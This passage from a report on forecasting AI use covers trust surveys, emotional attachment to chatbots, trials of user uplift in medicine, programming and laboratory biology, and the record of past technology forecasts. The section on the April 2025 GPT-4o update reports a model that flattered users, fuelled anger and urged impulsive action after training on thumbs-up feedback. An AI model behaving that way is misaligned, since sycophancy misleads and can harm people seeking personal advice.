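Surveys use "trust" to cover several beliefs. About six in ten Americans lack confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, and 71% think it will make their personal information less secure, according to Gottfried and colleagues. A person can hold both views and still ask a chatbot how to word an e-mail. These answers may be a good guide to what people want from regulators, but forecasters can't use them to calculate how many people will use AI.

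Trust is more informative about people who don't use a system. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey, 45% of non-users called inaccurate information a major reason for not using chatbots. Non-users are 51% of adults, so this group is about 23% of all adults. That figure is best treated as a rough upper limit on the new users that better accuracy alone would bring, because people could give several reasons and six in ten non-users called lack of interest a major one.

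A question about one system and one task should also predict reliance better than a question about AI in general. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who were more confident in the model than in the human forecaster usually chose the model. Surveys also need to ask about confidence in the alternative, because people equally confident in both mostly chose the human. Answers may change after people first see the system make a mistake, so a survey taken before launch can overstate reliance where only accuracy matters. On small tasks where AI seems to save effort, evidence from Yu, Cheng and colleagues suggests that even a direct question about use underestimates it.

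Low trust also doesn't mean that people will check what a system tells them, so an impact assessment that assumes sceptical users will catch most errors could be wrong. The medical student was as sceptical as anyone in the ethnographic study, but he still carried on for some time with a made-up figure. A German lawyer in the same study, who used chatbots for translation in her practice, said that wrong answers could be so believable that she struggled to tell them from correct ones.

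## What people prefer and become attached to

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning part of what the user had typed into a question. Weizenbaum knew how little the program could do, but *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) recounts that he was "startled" by how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with it. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room.

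Weizenbaum's secretary knew ELIZA was a simple program, but that didn't change how she responded to it. A forecaster who had only tested what ELIZA could do would have expected people to lose interest within minutes. Companies now have far more data about their users than Weizenbaum had, but they still misjudge what people will like and what they will miss when it is taken away.

Preferences are hard to forecast partly because "what people prefer" has several meanings. It can mean which of two answers people pick in a few seconds, which version they keep using over months, or what they say they want once they have had time to think. Suppose someone shows a chatbot a weak business plan. They might give a thumbs-up to the answer that praises it, return to the chatbot for months because it is encouraging, and say after losing their savings that they would rather have had honest criticism. A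 forecast based on the thumbs-up would not predict that later judgement.

### The flattering update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release it.

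In one stage of training, OpenAI scores a model's responses with a set of reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Some signals reward correct or safe answers, and others reward answers that users like. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with changes to the model's memory and training data, weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

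OpenAI then tested the combined update. It did well on most of the company's standard test questions, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Some of the expert staff who talked to the model before release said that it "felt" slightly off, but they complained about its tone and style and did not mention flattery. None of the release tests measured flattery. OpenAI chose to go with the users' apparent approval over the testers' doubts.

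OpenAI fully rolled out the update on Friday, April 25. On Sunday it changed the model's instructions because of what it had seen since the launch, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI says launching the update was "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed because OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up clicks, among other things, and the company had just trained the model partly on those clicks. A model trained to get thumbs-ups will tend to get them in a test, whether or not people are better off.

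In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. That is plausible, but the GPT-4o update was live for only a few days, so nobody saw what people would have chosen in the long run. Some might have tired of the flattery, and others might have used ChatGPT more because of it. OpenAI's written principles for its models discourage flattery, so it had a reason to withdraw the update either way.

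OpenAI had also misjudged what people would use ChatGPT for. It admitted that people were asking for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a main focus of its work. Flattery matters much more when someone asks whether to leave a marriage than when someone wants a spreadsheet formula, where it does little harm.

### GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it began removing GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT without notice, and old conversations reopened in GPT-5. Willison (2025) recorded in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that by noon in California on August 8, Altman had promised on Reddit to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By August 12 all paying users had it again, and Altman said they would get plenty of notice before OpenAI ever removed it.

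Altman conceded that OpenAI had "underestimated" how much people cared about the things they liked in GPT-4o, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways, according to IBNS (2025). Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* reports that, a week after the launch, he told a group of reporters that the company had assumed just about everyone would be happy with an upgrade. It had not considered that some users had a parasocial relationship with the old model, a one-sided bond like a fan's with a celebrity. Altman himself felt "not an ounce" of grief for GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Heath (2025), in *ChatGPT won't remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*, that the "level of attachment" had surprised him.

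The forecast was wrong because people don't always prefer the better model. GPT-5 had improved at coding and reasoning, which OpenAI's staff could measure, but many of the people who protested cared about warmth, and some used GPT-4o for role play or company. Like Weizenbaum's secretary, they weren't necessarily confused about what they were talking to. In a post on OpenAI's user forum titled *OpenAI is taking GPT-4o away from me despite promising they wouldn't*, a subscriber wrote that they had known from the start that GPT-4o was an AI but still formed a very strong emotional connection to it.

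But attachment doesn't account for all of the protest. VentureBeat reported that the system for choosing between versions of GPT-5 broke down for part of the first day, which by Altman's account made the model seem "way dumber". Users also posted examples of basic mistakes in maths and logic. Others had lost a way of working. One subscriber, quoted in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025), had used one model for creative ideas, another for logic and a third for writing. We therefore can't tell from the number of complaints how many people missed GPT-4o as a companion.

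OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and the company said that newer models offered more warmth and control over tone. Users protested again, and some tried to rebuild GPT-4o through OpenAI's developer API, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). This time OpenAI retired the model on the announced date.

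### Emotional use in logs and in a trial

OpenAI had some evidence about attachment before either episode. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a study by researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, combined an analysis of logs with a randomized trial.

The log study focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. The researchers compared a random sample of its users with "power users", people who ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. They used a language model to look for signs of loneliness, emotional dependence and the like in more than 3 million conversations. Power users' conversations contained more of these signs. Most people in the sample used ChatGPT in a fairly neutral or practical way, but a small group produced a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations.

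The researchers also studied a separate set of about 400,000 conversations and found most of the signs three to ten times as often in spoken ones as in typed ones. People who choose to speak may differ from those who type, so the voice itself may not be the cause. Still, a forecaster who estimated attachment from typed chats alone would probably underestimate it for a spoken assistant.

In November 2024 OpenAI surveyed two groups of ChatGPT users, one of them power users, and received 4,076 replies. Power users were only slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, and only a minority of either group did. Both groups appeared sensitive to changes in the model's voice or personality, and power users reported slightly more distress. OpenAI had therefore asked users nearly the right question nine months before it removed GPT-4o. But it compared the groups by their average answers, which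 can look mild even if a few people would be very upset.

In the trial, 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to different versions, including text and voice, and gave them different instructions on how to use it. They then measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. People who used voice did better than those who typed, once the researchers adjusted for time spent using ChatGPT. Those who used it longest, and those who were lonely at the start, did worse.

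These results are easy to overstate. The researchers assigned the version, but participants largely decided how much to talk, so the trial can't show that heavy use makes people dependent, since lonely people may also talk more. The advantage of voice is also uncertain. The version can affect how long people talk, so adjusting for time spent may hide part of the version's effect or create a false one. Most participants were also light users. Participants had 31,857 conversations in total, a little over one per person per day, which is far from the habits of someone who grieves for a model.

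### Forecasts of daily companionship

The median expert on the LEAP panel expected 10% of American adults to report using AI for companionship every day by the end of 2027, 15% by the end of 2030 and 30% by the end of 2040, according to Murphy and colleagues. The middle half of the experts' forecasts ranged from 11% to 25% for 2030 and from 16% to 40% for 2040. The public's median forecast for 2040 was 20%.

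Some panelists compared AI companions to Facebook, which about half of American adults used daily in 2021. Others expected speakers, cars and glasses to bring companionship to people who weren't looking for it, through many short exchanges a day. The sceptics thought the novelty would wear off or that most people would find an artificial companion unfulfilling. One panelist expected growth because young teenagers already used AI for companionship much more than adults did. Pew's figures on emotional support don't fit that argument. *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) gives a share well below the one in five young adults in Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

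The panel's baseline was a July 2025 poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, in which 6% of adults used AI for companionship daily and 16% had done so at least once. Three surveys from 2026 give an idea of what has happened since: Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps*, and *The Rise of AI Companions* from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center.

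| Survey | What people said they did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, July 2025 | Use AI for companionship daily | 6% |
| AP-NORC, July 2025 | Have ever used AI for companionship | 16% |
| Pew, February 2026 | Ever use chatbots for companionship | 4% |
| Pew, February 2026 | Ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Verasight, May 2026 | Have ever used a companion app | 35% |
| Verasight, May 2026 | Are frequent users of companion apps | 8% |
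| Elon, May 2026 | Used AI for any of seven personal purposes in six months | 27% of internet users |

Pew found a smaller share of people who ever use chatbots for companionship than AP-NORC found doing so every day. Sampling error and wording probably explain the difference, since it seems unlikely that companionship became less common in the seven months between the surveys. AP-NORC let respondents decide what counted as companionship. The Elon figure is high because one of the seven purposes it counts is amusing oneself.

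The Elon survey gives a rough upper limit on daily use of AI for company. It found that 27% of adult internet users had used AI for a personal purpose, and 36% of that group, or about 10% of adult internet users, used a chatbot every day for any reason. Even if all of these daily users used it for company every day, the share in May 2026 would only just have matched the panel's forecast for the end of 2027. The true share is probably much lower, since only 20% of those who had used AI for a personal purpose, or about 5% of internet users, had turned to it when they felt lonely.

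The result will depend heavily on which poll is used to settle the question. The panel's rules accept polls that ask about emotional support or social interaction as well as companionship, and in Pew's survey emotional support was two and a half times as common as companionship. The panel's baseline for work hours was too low, but its baseline for companionship may have been too high, at least if the term means what Pew's respondents took it to mean.

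The longer forecasts also depend on whether people act on their considered judgement. In another Pew survey, of 3,488 adults in June 2026, 39% said that chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, and 19% said the opposite (Becker's Behavioral Health, *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support*, 2026). Among adults under 30, who are the most likely to use chatbots for emotional support, 49% said that chatbots do more to hurt, the Pew Research Center reports. If that disapproval leads to stigma or regulation, the forecast of 30% by 2040 looks too high. But chatbot use in general has grown despite pessimism about AI and users' worries about themselves. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 39% of users felt they were becoming too dependent on language models for answers.

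### How small is a small share?

Altman responded to the GPT-5 protests by saying that only "a very small percentage" of users have parasocial relationships with a model. The evidence partly supports this. By January 2026, only 0.1% of users were choosing GPT-4o each day. In the log study, most people used ChatGPT for practical things, and relationships and personal reflection made up about 2% of messages. OpenAI was also right that most people would accept the new model, since nearly all use moved to GPT-5's successors.

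The share of people who feel some attachment to AI is far above 0.1%. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in 2025, so if the 0.1% figure refers to all of them, it means 800,000 people. Only paying users could choose GPT-4o after August 2025, so if one user in twenty pays, 0.1% of all users is 2% of those who had the choice. The figure also measures attachment to only one ageing model, five months after OpenAI had made another the default. In the Elon survey, 31% of people who used AI for personal purposes called it a friend, and 24% said they would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to it about personal matters. Those are about 8% and 6% of adult internet users. Saying they would miss it is only a stated preference, and 59% of the same group would rather talk to friends or family, against 11% who would rather talk to AI.

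A small share of users hardly affects a forecast of total use, but it can be decisive for a forecast of protest, since a minority of users got OpenAI to reverse its decision within a day. It also matters for a forecast of harm if the people most attached to a model are the ones most at risk when it flatters them or disappears.

Altman also described a much larger group. Futurism quotes him as saying that hundreds of millions of people don't have a parasocial relationship with ChatGPT but got used to it validating and supporting them. Each may care only a little, but together they are most of the company's customers, and a count of parasocial relationships leaves them out. People don't always approve of what they have got used to. In the Elon survey, 55% of those who used AI for personal purposes said it validated their feelings, and 35% said it sometimes agreed with them too much.

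## Why a capable system does not predict what people achieve with it

Forecasters often use a system's benchmark scores to predict how well people will do with it. Benchmarks are standard sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. Forecasters might assume, for example, that if a chatbot passes medical licensing exams, people who describe their symptoms to it will get good advice.

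Forecasts that infer what people will achieve from what a system can do skip several steps. A benchmark supplies a complete, clearly worded question and scores the answer. Someone using the system at home has to decide what to ask, include the details that matter, recognise a good answer among bad ones, and then do by hand whatever the system can't. Trials in medicine, programming and laboratory biology have measured how much of a system's capability is lost in these steps.

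### Ten medical scenarios

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 adults in Britain to imagine they were the patient in a short written scenario. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) or, as a control, whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

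| | Share with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Conversations between participants and models | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| Final answers of participants who used a model | under 34.5% |
| Final answers of the control group | at most about 48% |

The last figure is converted from an odds ratio. Bean and colleagues report that the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with participants who used a model. On average, a relevant condition was 26 percentage points less likely to come up in a conversation than when the model had the full scenario, and at least another 34 points less likely to appear in the participant's final answer. Participants with a model chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group, while the models alone did so 56.3% of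 the time.

Some of the loss came from details people left out. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 the user began with only part of the necessary information, though seven of those users added more later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could suggest. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

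Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than picking at random.

Tests without real users would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. They also had a language model play the patient. It named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and it did poorly on different scenarios than they did. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) suggests that exam scores mislead because somebody has already turned a vague worry into a clear clinical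 case before the question begins, while a real patient may play down a symptom or ask about the wrong thing.

The participants weren't ill, and people frightened by their own symptoms might describe them either more or less carefully. The scenarios also covered common conditions, for which a web search may work well. The trial is therefore better evidence that exam scores overstate what users achieve than that chatbots are worse than a search engine.

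### Programmers who expected to save time

Experienced programmers seem better placed than patients, since they know what to ask and can test the answer. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 of them in the first half of 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The developers listed real tasks on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI tools. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each.

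The researchers also described the study in detail to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, some of them from leading AI companies, and offered most of them up to $50 for an accurate forecast.

| | Change in time when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
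| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The economists missed by 58 percentage points and the developers by 43. The measured slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but every forecast is far outside that range. Payment for accuracy should have reduced any temptation to oversell, so these look like honest errors. The developers were otherwise fairly good at estimating their own work, and their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. They knew which tasks were long but were wrong about whether AI would shorten them, and they hardly changed their opinion after doing the work. Yu, Cheng and colleagues found similar optimism on short tasks.

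Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code it wrote. They knew their projects very well, including unwritten conventions that the AI had no way to learn. In early tests on some of these projects, an AI agent working alone could often write the core of a solution, but it typically left out documentation or tests that the project required. A benchmark that checked only whether the code worked might count that as a success, but a developer would still have to add the missing parts.

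The developers were free to ignore the AI, so being allowed to use it should not have slowed them down if they used it only where it saved time. They may have misjudged when it would help, or accepted slower work because it took less effort, as some of them reported. Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence on how much the reduced effort mattered. They also warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might save a lot of time.

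### Developers who refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports that ten of the original developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both estimates suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include no effect.

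METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers would no longer do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people more reluctant. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, so they struggled to say how long any one task had taken.

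The missing people and tasks are probably the ones where AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speed-up is larger than its estimates. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), is consistent with that view. It estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. By then, developers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help.

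The refusals show a strong preference for working with AI, but they do not prove large gains, because the developers in the first trial believed that AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. Self-reports have the same weakness. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. When asked about the value of their work, which excludes the benefit of doing unimportant things quickly, they gave medians between 1.4 and 2 times. On one of these questions, the median respondent put the gain at 2 times in March 2026 and predicted that it would be 2.5 times a year later. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could examine published work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change.

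Even when AI helps programmers write more code, their company may not deliver more software to its customers. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted coding agents, their programmers added 30% more lines of code, but the number of finished tasks and projects did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. People still had to review the code, and reviews took longer and more often led to revisions. The firms chose when to adopt, so this is weaker evidence of cause than a randomized trial. Still, a forecaster who multiplied each programmer's gain in code by the number of programmers would have greatly overestimated how much more software the firms finished.

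### Novices in a biology laboratory

Biosecurity researchers worry that AI could help beginners do dangerous laboratory work, and benchmarks have supported that concern. By early 2025, one OpenAI model outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether beginners could use such knowledge. The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and ran an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Participants worked without instruction, and the main measure was how many completed three core tasks.

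In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected forecasts from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. The errors in the table are on the same log scale as the uptake errors.

| Median forecast | Finish with AI | Error | Finish without AI | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 16% | +1.6 | 8% | +0.3 |
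| All 77 forecasters | 27% | +2.4 | 12% | +0.9 |
| Virologists | 40% | +2.9 | 30% | +2.2 |
| Actual result | 5.2% | | 6.6% | |

The virologists, who knew the most about the laboratory work, made the least accurate forecasts. The superforecasters were very nearly right about novices without AI, and the biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The groups were small, though, so the differences between them could be due to chance. Parry and colleagues found the same ranking in more than 75% of the samples they redrew from their data, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

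Forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would finish, but it is less clear that they overestimated how much AI would help. The medians for the whole group imply that AI would make a novice 2.25 times as likely to finish. Only nine people finished, four with AI and five without, so the confidence interval for the observed ratio is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, and includes the forecast. The virologists' medians imply a ratio of 1.3, which matches an uncertain estimate that Hong and colleagues made afterwards by pooling results from all five tasks in the study. The virologists' biggest mistake was overestimating what beginners can do in a laboratory, with or without AI.

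The researchers made a similar mistake. They had planned the trial assuming that 40.4% would finish with AI and 18.8% without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. AI may therefore still have given a moderate benefit, and there were signs of one. At 21 of the 22 stages tracked, a larger share of the AI group had got that far. On one task, 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the group without it, a difference just short of statistical significance.

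The trial suggests some reasons why a model that outscored virologists did not help participants more. The models often gave wrong advice on which materials to use, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to use one's hands. During the trial, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

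### Novices at a computer

AI can help beginners a great deal when the work stays on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had only the internet, and others also had several language models, including some of those used in the laboratory trial. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or about three and a half times as high. The researchers report that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. On three of the four benchmarks with results from human experts, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

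The contrast with the laboratory trial probably has more to do with the tasks than the models. In the computer study, novices only had to provide an answer, so they could submit a good one from a model. In the laboratory, they still had to carry it out. Results also depend on what the comparison group has. On one benchmark, the researchers gave everyone the key published paper, and novices with AI did no better than novices without AI.

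The models alone often beat the novices using them. On one set of molecular-biology questions, the best model alone scored 49%, while novices with AI scored 25%. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so some of the gap probably came from novices rejecting good answers. But telling people to trust the model more would be risky, because they were poor judges of when an answer was right. Among novices who said they were 100% confident, those with AI scored about 45% and those without it scored about 35%.

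On one benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, novices with AI did better than either novices or AI alone. They scored 28% on its very hard academic questions, while the best model alone scored 21%. Cheating or luck may partly explain this result, since a few participants found some of the questions posted online and the researchers stopped collecting data on that benchmark early.

### How quickly the results date

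New models come out much faster than trials can be run and published. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published them in February 2026. Four days later, OpenAI retired GPT-4o, one of the three models they had tested, from ChatGPT. One of the people who ran the laboratory trial wrote in a METR article that AI companies released four new leading models while it was still running. The article proposes repeating such trials about every six months to check what benchmark scores mean for users.

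Newer models could close some of the gaps. A chatbot that asked patients the right questions could learn about symptoms they had left out, and a coding agent that wrote its own tests and documentation would leave less for the developer to do. Other losses may shrink more slowly, such as those caused by a beginner's lack of manual skill or a reviewer's limited time. Forecasters who had seen the laboratory result expected only modest progress. Their median estimate of outbreak risk fell slightly, and they predicted that 7% of novices with AI would finish if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030.

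METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a way to run trials when people won't work without AI. Researchers give each participant a randomly chosen model. In a pilot, participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a language model. Those with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot covered one task and compared two models rather than AI with no AI, but it suggests that one new model can make a measurement of uplift badly out of date.

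Benchmarks still overstate what the newest models can do at work, even when no user is involved. The research group Epoch AI gave six of these models tasks from its own staff's work. Kelly Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees, not even the two at the top of its own index of benchmark scores.

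## Whether forecasts of use are worse than forecasts of technology

AT&T expected far too many people to want a Picturephone, OC&C expected far too much shopping by voice, and OpenAI did not foresee how many people would miss GPT-4o. Cases like these suggest that technologists understand machines but misjudge people. That charge combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- Technologists make large errors about users.
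- Their errors lean one way, usually towards too much use.
- They make larger errors about users than about what the technology will be able to do.

A forecaster can make large errors about users without consistently erring in one direction, and can make equally large errors about machines. To test the claims, researchers have to score whole sets of forecasts, including forgotten ones.

### Famous wrong predictions

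Lists of failed predictions are popular in talks and articles about technology. According to one USENIX conference slide, *Who said that?*, a chairman of IBM expected a world market for five computers, the head of a computer company saw no reason to have a computer at home, and a US patents commissioner declared in 1899 that everything had already been invented.

Such a list can't show how often forecasts fail. If technologists made 10,000 public forecasts in a century and got 1% of them badly wrong, there would be 100 embarrassing quotations, enough to fill a book. If they got 60% badly wrong, the book might contain the same 100. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) found that writers who think long-range forecasting is feasible list a few forecasts that came true, while writers who doubt it list a few that failed badly.

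The choice of examples also determines which way the errors seem to lean. In all five quotations on the slide, someone expects too little of a technology. A list of failed products, such as the Picturephone, would suggest that technologists expect too much.

Some of the most famous predictions may not be real. Kevin Maney of USA Today checked about six well-known quotations from the technology industry and found only one genuine, according to Bott's *a fine job of debunking bogus quotes* (2005). Maney, who had written a book about the IBM chairman Thomas Watson, doubts that Watson ever made the remark about five computers. The IEEE Computer Society's biography of Watson calls it "probably apocryphal".

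Freakonomics cites the Yale Book of Quotations, which traces the remark to an IBM stockholders' meeting in April 1953. Watson's son, Thomas Watson Jr., told the meeting that IBM had taken the plan for a new machine, the 701, to about 20 organisations that might use one. The company had expected five orders and got 18. Its forecast, which covered only one model and those 20 or so possible customers, was too low by a factor of 3.6, an error of −1.8 on the log scale used for uptake. Sciencebase's *Predictive text* (2015) suggests another source for the idea. In 1946 Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist and head of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, thought it "very possible" that one machine could solve all the problems the whole country would give it. Darwin's forecast is rarely quoted, though it was much worse than IBM's.

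TechRadar's *There is no reason for any individual to have a computer* presents the remark in its title as a seemingly stunning miscalculation. The remark is traditionally attributed to a 1977 speech by Ken Olsen, co-founder of Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Fred Shapiro found no record of it from anywhere near that year, including in Time magazine, which people often name as the source (*Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote*, 2016), and Snopes rates the story a legend. According to TechSpot, Olsen admitted to the words but said he had meant computers that would run a house, and he had a computer at home at the time. A contributor to the American Dialect Society's discussion of the quotation reads a later interview with Olsen as a denial. In another press report, which Goranson found, Olsen said that home computers were "in closets unused". That is a claim about whether people kept using them,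 and he may have been right about many of the early machines.

### How large the errors are

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions that Americans made in those fifty years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. People with general technical expertise did at best slightly better than others, and expertise in the subject of the prediction made no difference. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change.

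A second study, *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), assessed 100 technical innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in *The Year 2000* (1967) as very likely by the end of the century. Eight experts from industry and universities independently rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% of the forecasts met that standard. The share was about 80% in computing and communications, and about half or less in every other field. Albright attributes the better results in computing and communications to the steady rate at which computing was already getting cheaper and more powerful in 1967.

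It is hard to tell whether 45% is a good score. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, points out that there is no baseline, because nobody asked other informed people in 1967 to judge the same 100 innovations. Anyone can score high by predicting only safe things, but Kahn and Wiener's list included human hibernation. Muehlhauser is surer that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates that gave these innovations "a great likelihood". They also listed 25 less likely innovations and gave those odds as high as five to one, or 83%, so the main hundred should have been more likely still.

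That confidence worsened their Brier score, on which lower is better. If they gave each innovation a probability of 92% and 45 of the 100 arrived, their average score was 0.47. Giving every item 50% would have scored 0.25. Muehlhauser considers a milder reading, in which "a great likelihood" could mean as little as 65%, but even then the score would be 0.29.

The largest of these studies is Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy. Mullins's team took 761 forecasts from 16 documents, all made at least ten years ahead, and determined the outcomes of 435. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period before or after the predicted date. For example, a prediction made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. About 35% of the forecasts succeeded. The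 success rate was 37% for forecasts of technology, 41% for population and 18% for the economy.

Mullins concludes that every forecasting method beat an uninformed guess, but Muehlhauser, who ordered the study, is not convinced by how it modeled such a guess. The 326 forecasts without an established outcome may also differ from the rest. Population forecasts are easy to check because the United Nations publishes the figures, but there may be no statistic for checking a forecast that households will commonly use some device.

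The first claim has good support for long-range forecasts about technology in general, since more than half failed in each of the three studies. But the researchers counted hits and misses, so their results show how often forecasts fail, not how far off they are. Forecasts over shorter periods do better. Fye and colleagues (2013) tested nine attributes of a forecast in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* and found that only the method and the time horizon made a significant difference.

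### Raters who know the outcome

All these scores depend on someone deciding what a forecast meant. One forecast from 1964 expected a central data store "with wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser notes that the growth of the internet could make this true in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Albright's raters agreed about satellite broadcasts to home receivers but disagreed about "new techniques for keeping physically fit". Mullins's team needed moderate or heavy interpretation for 41% of the forecasts they checked. One of these, from 1964, expected soldiers to have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984. Because the bazooka dates from 1942, the checkers assumed they had misunderstood the forecast.

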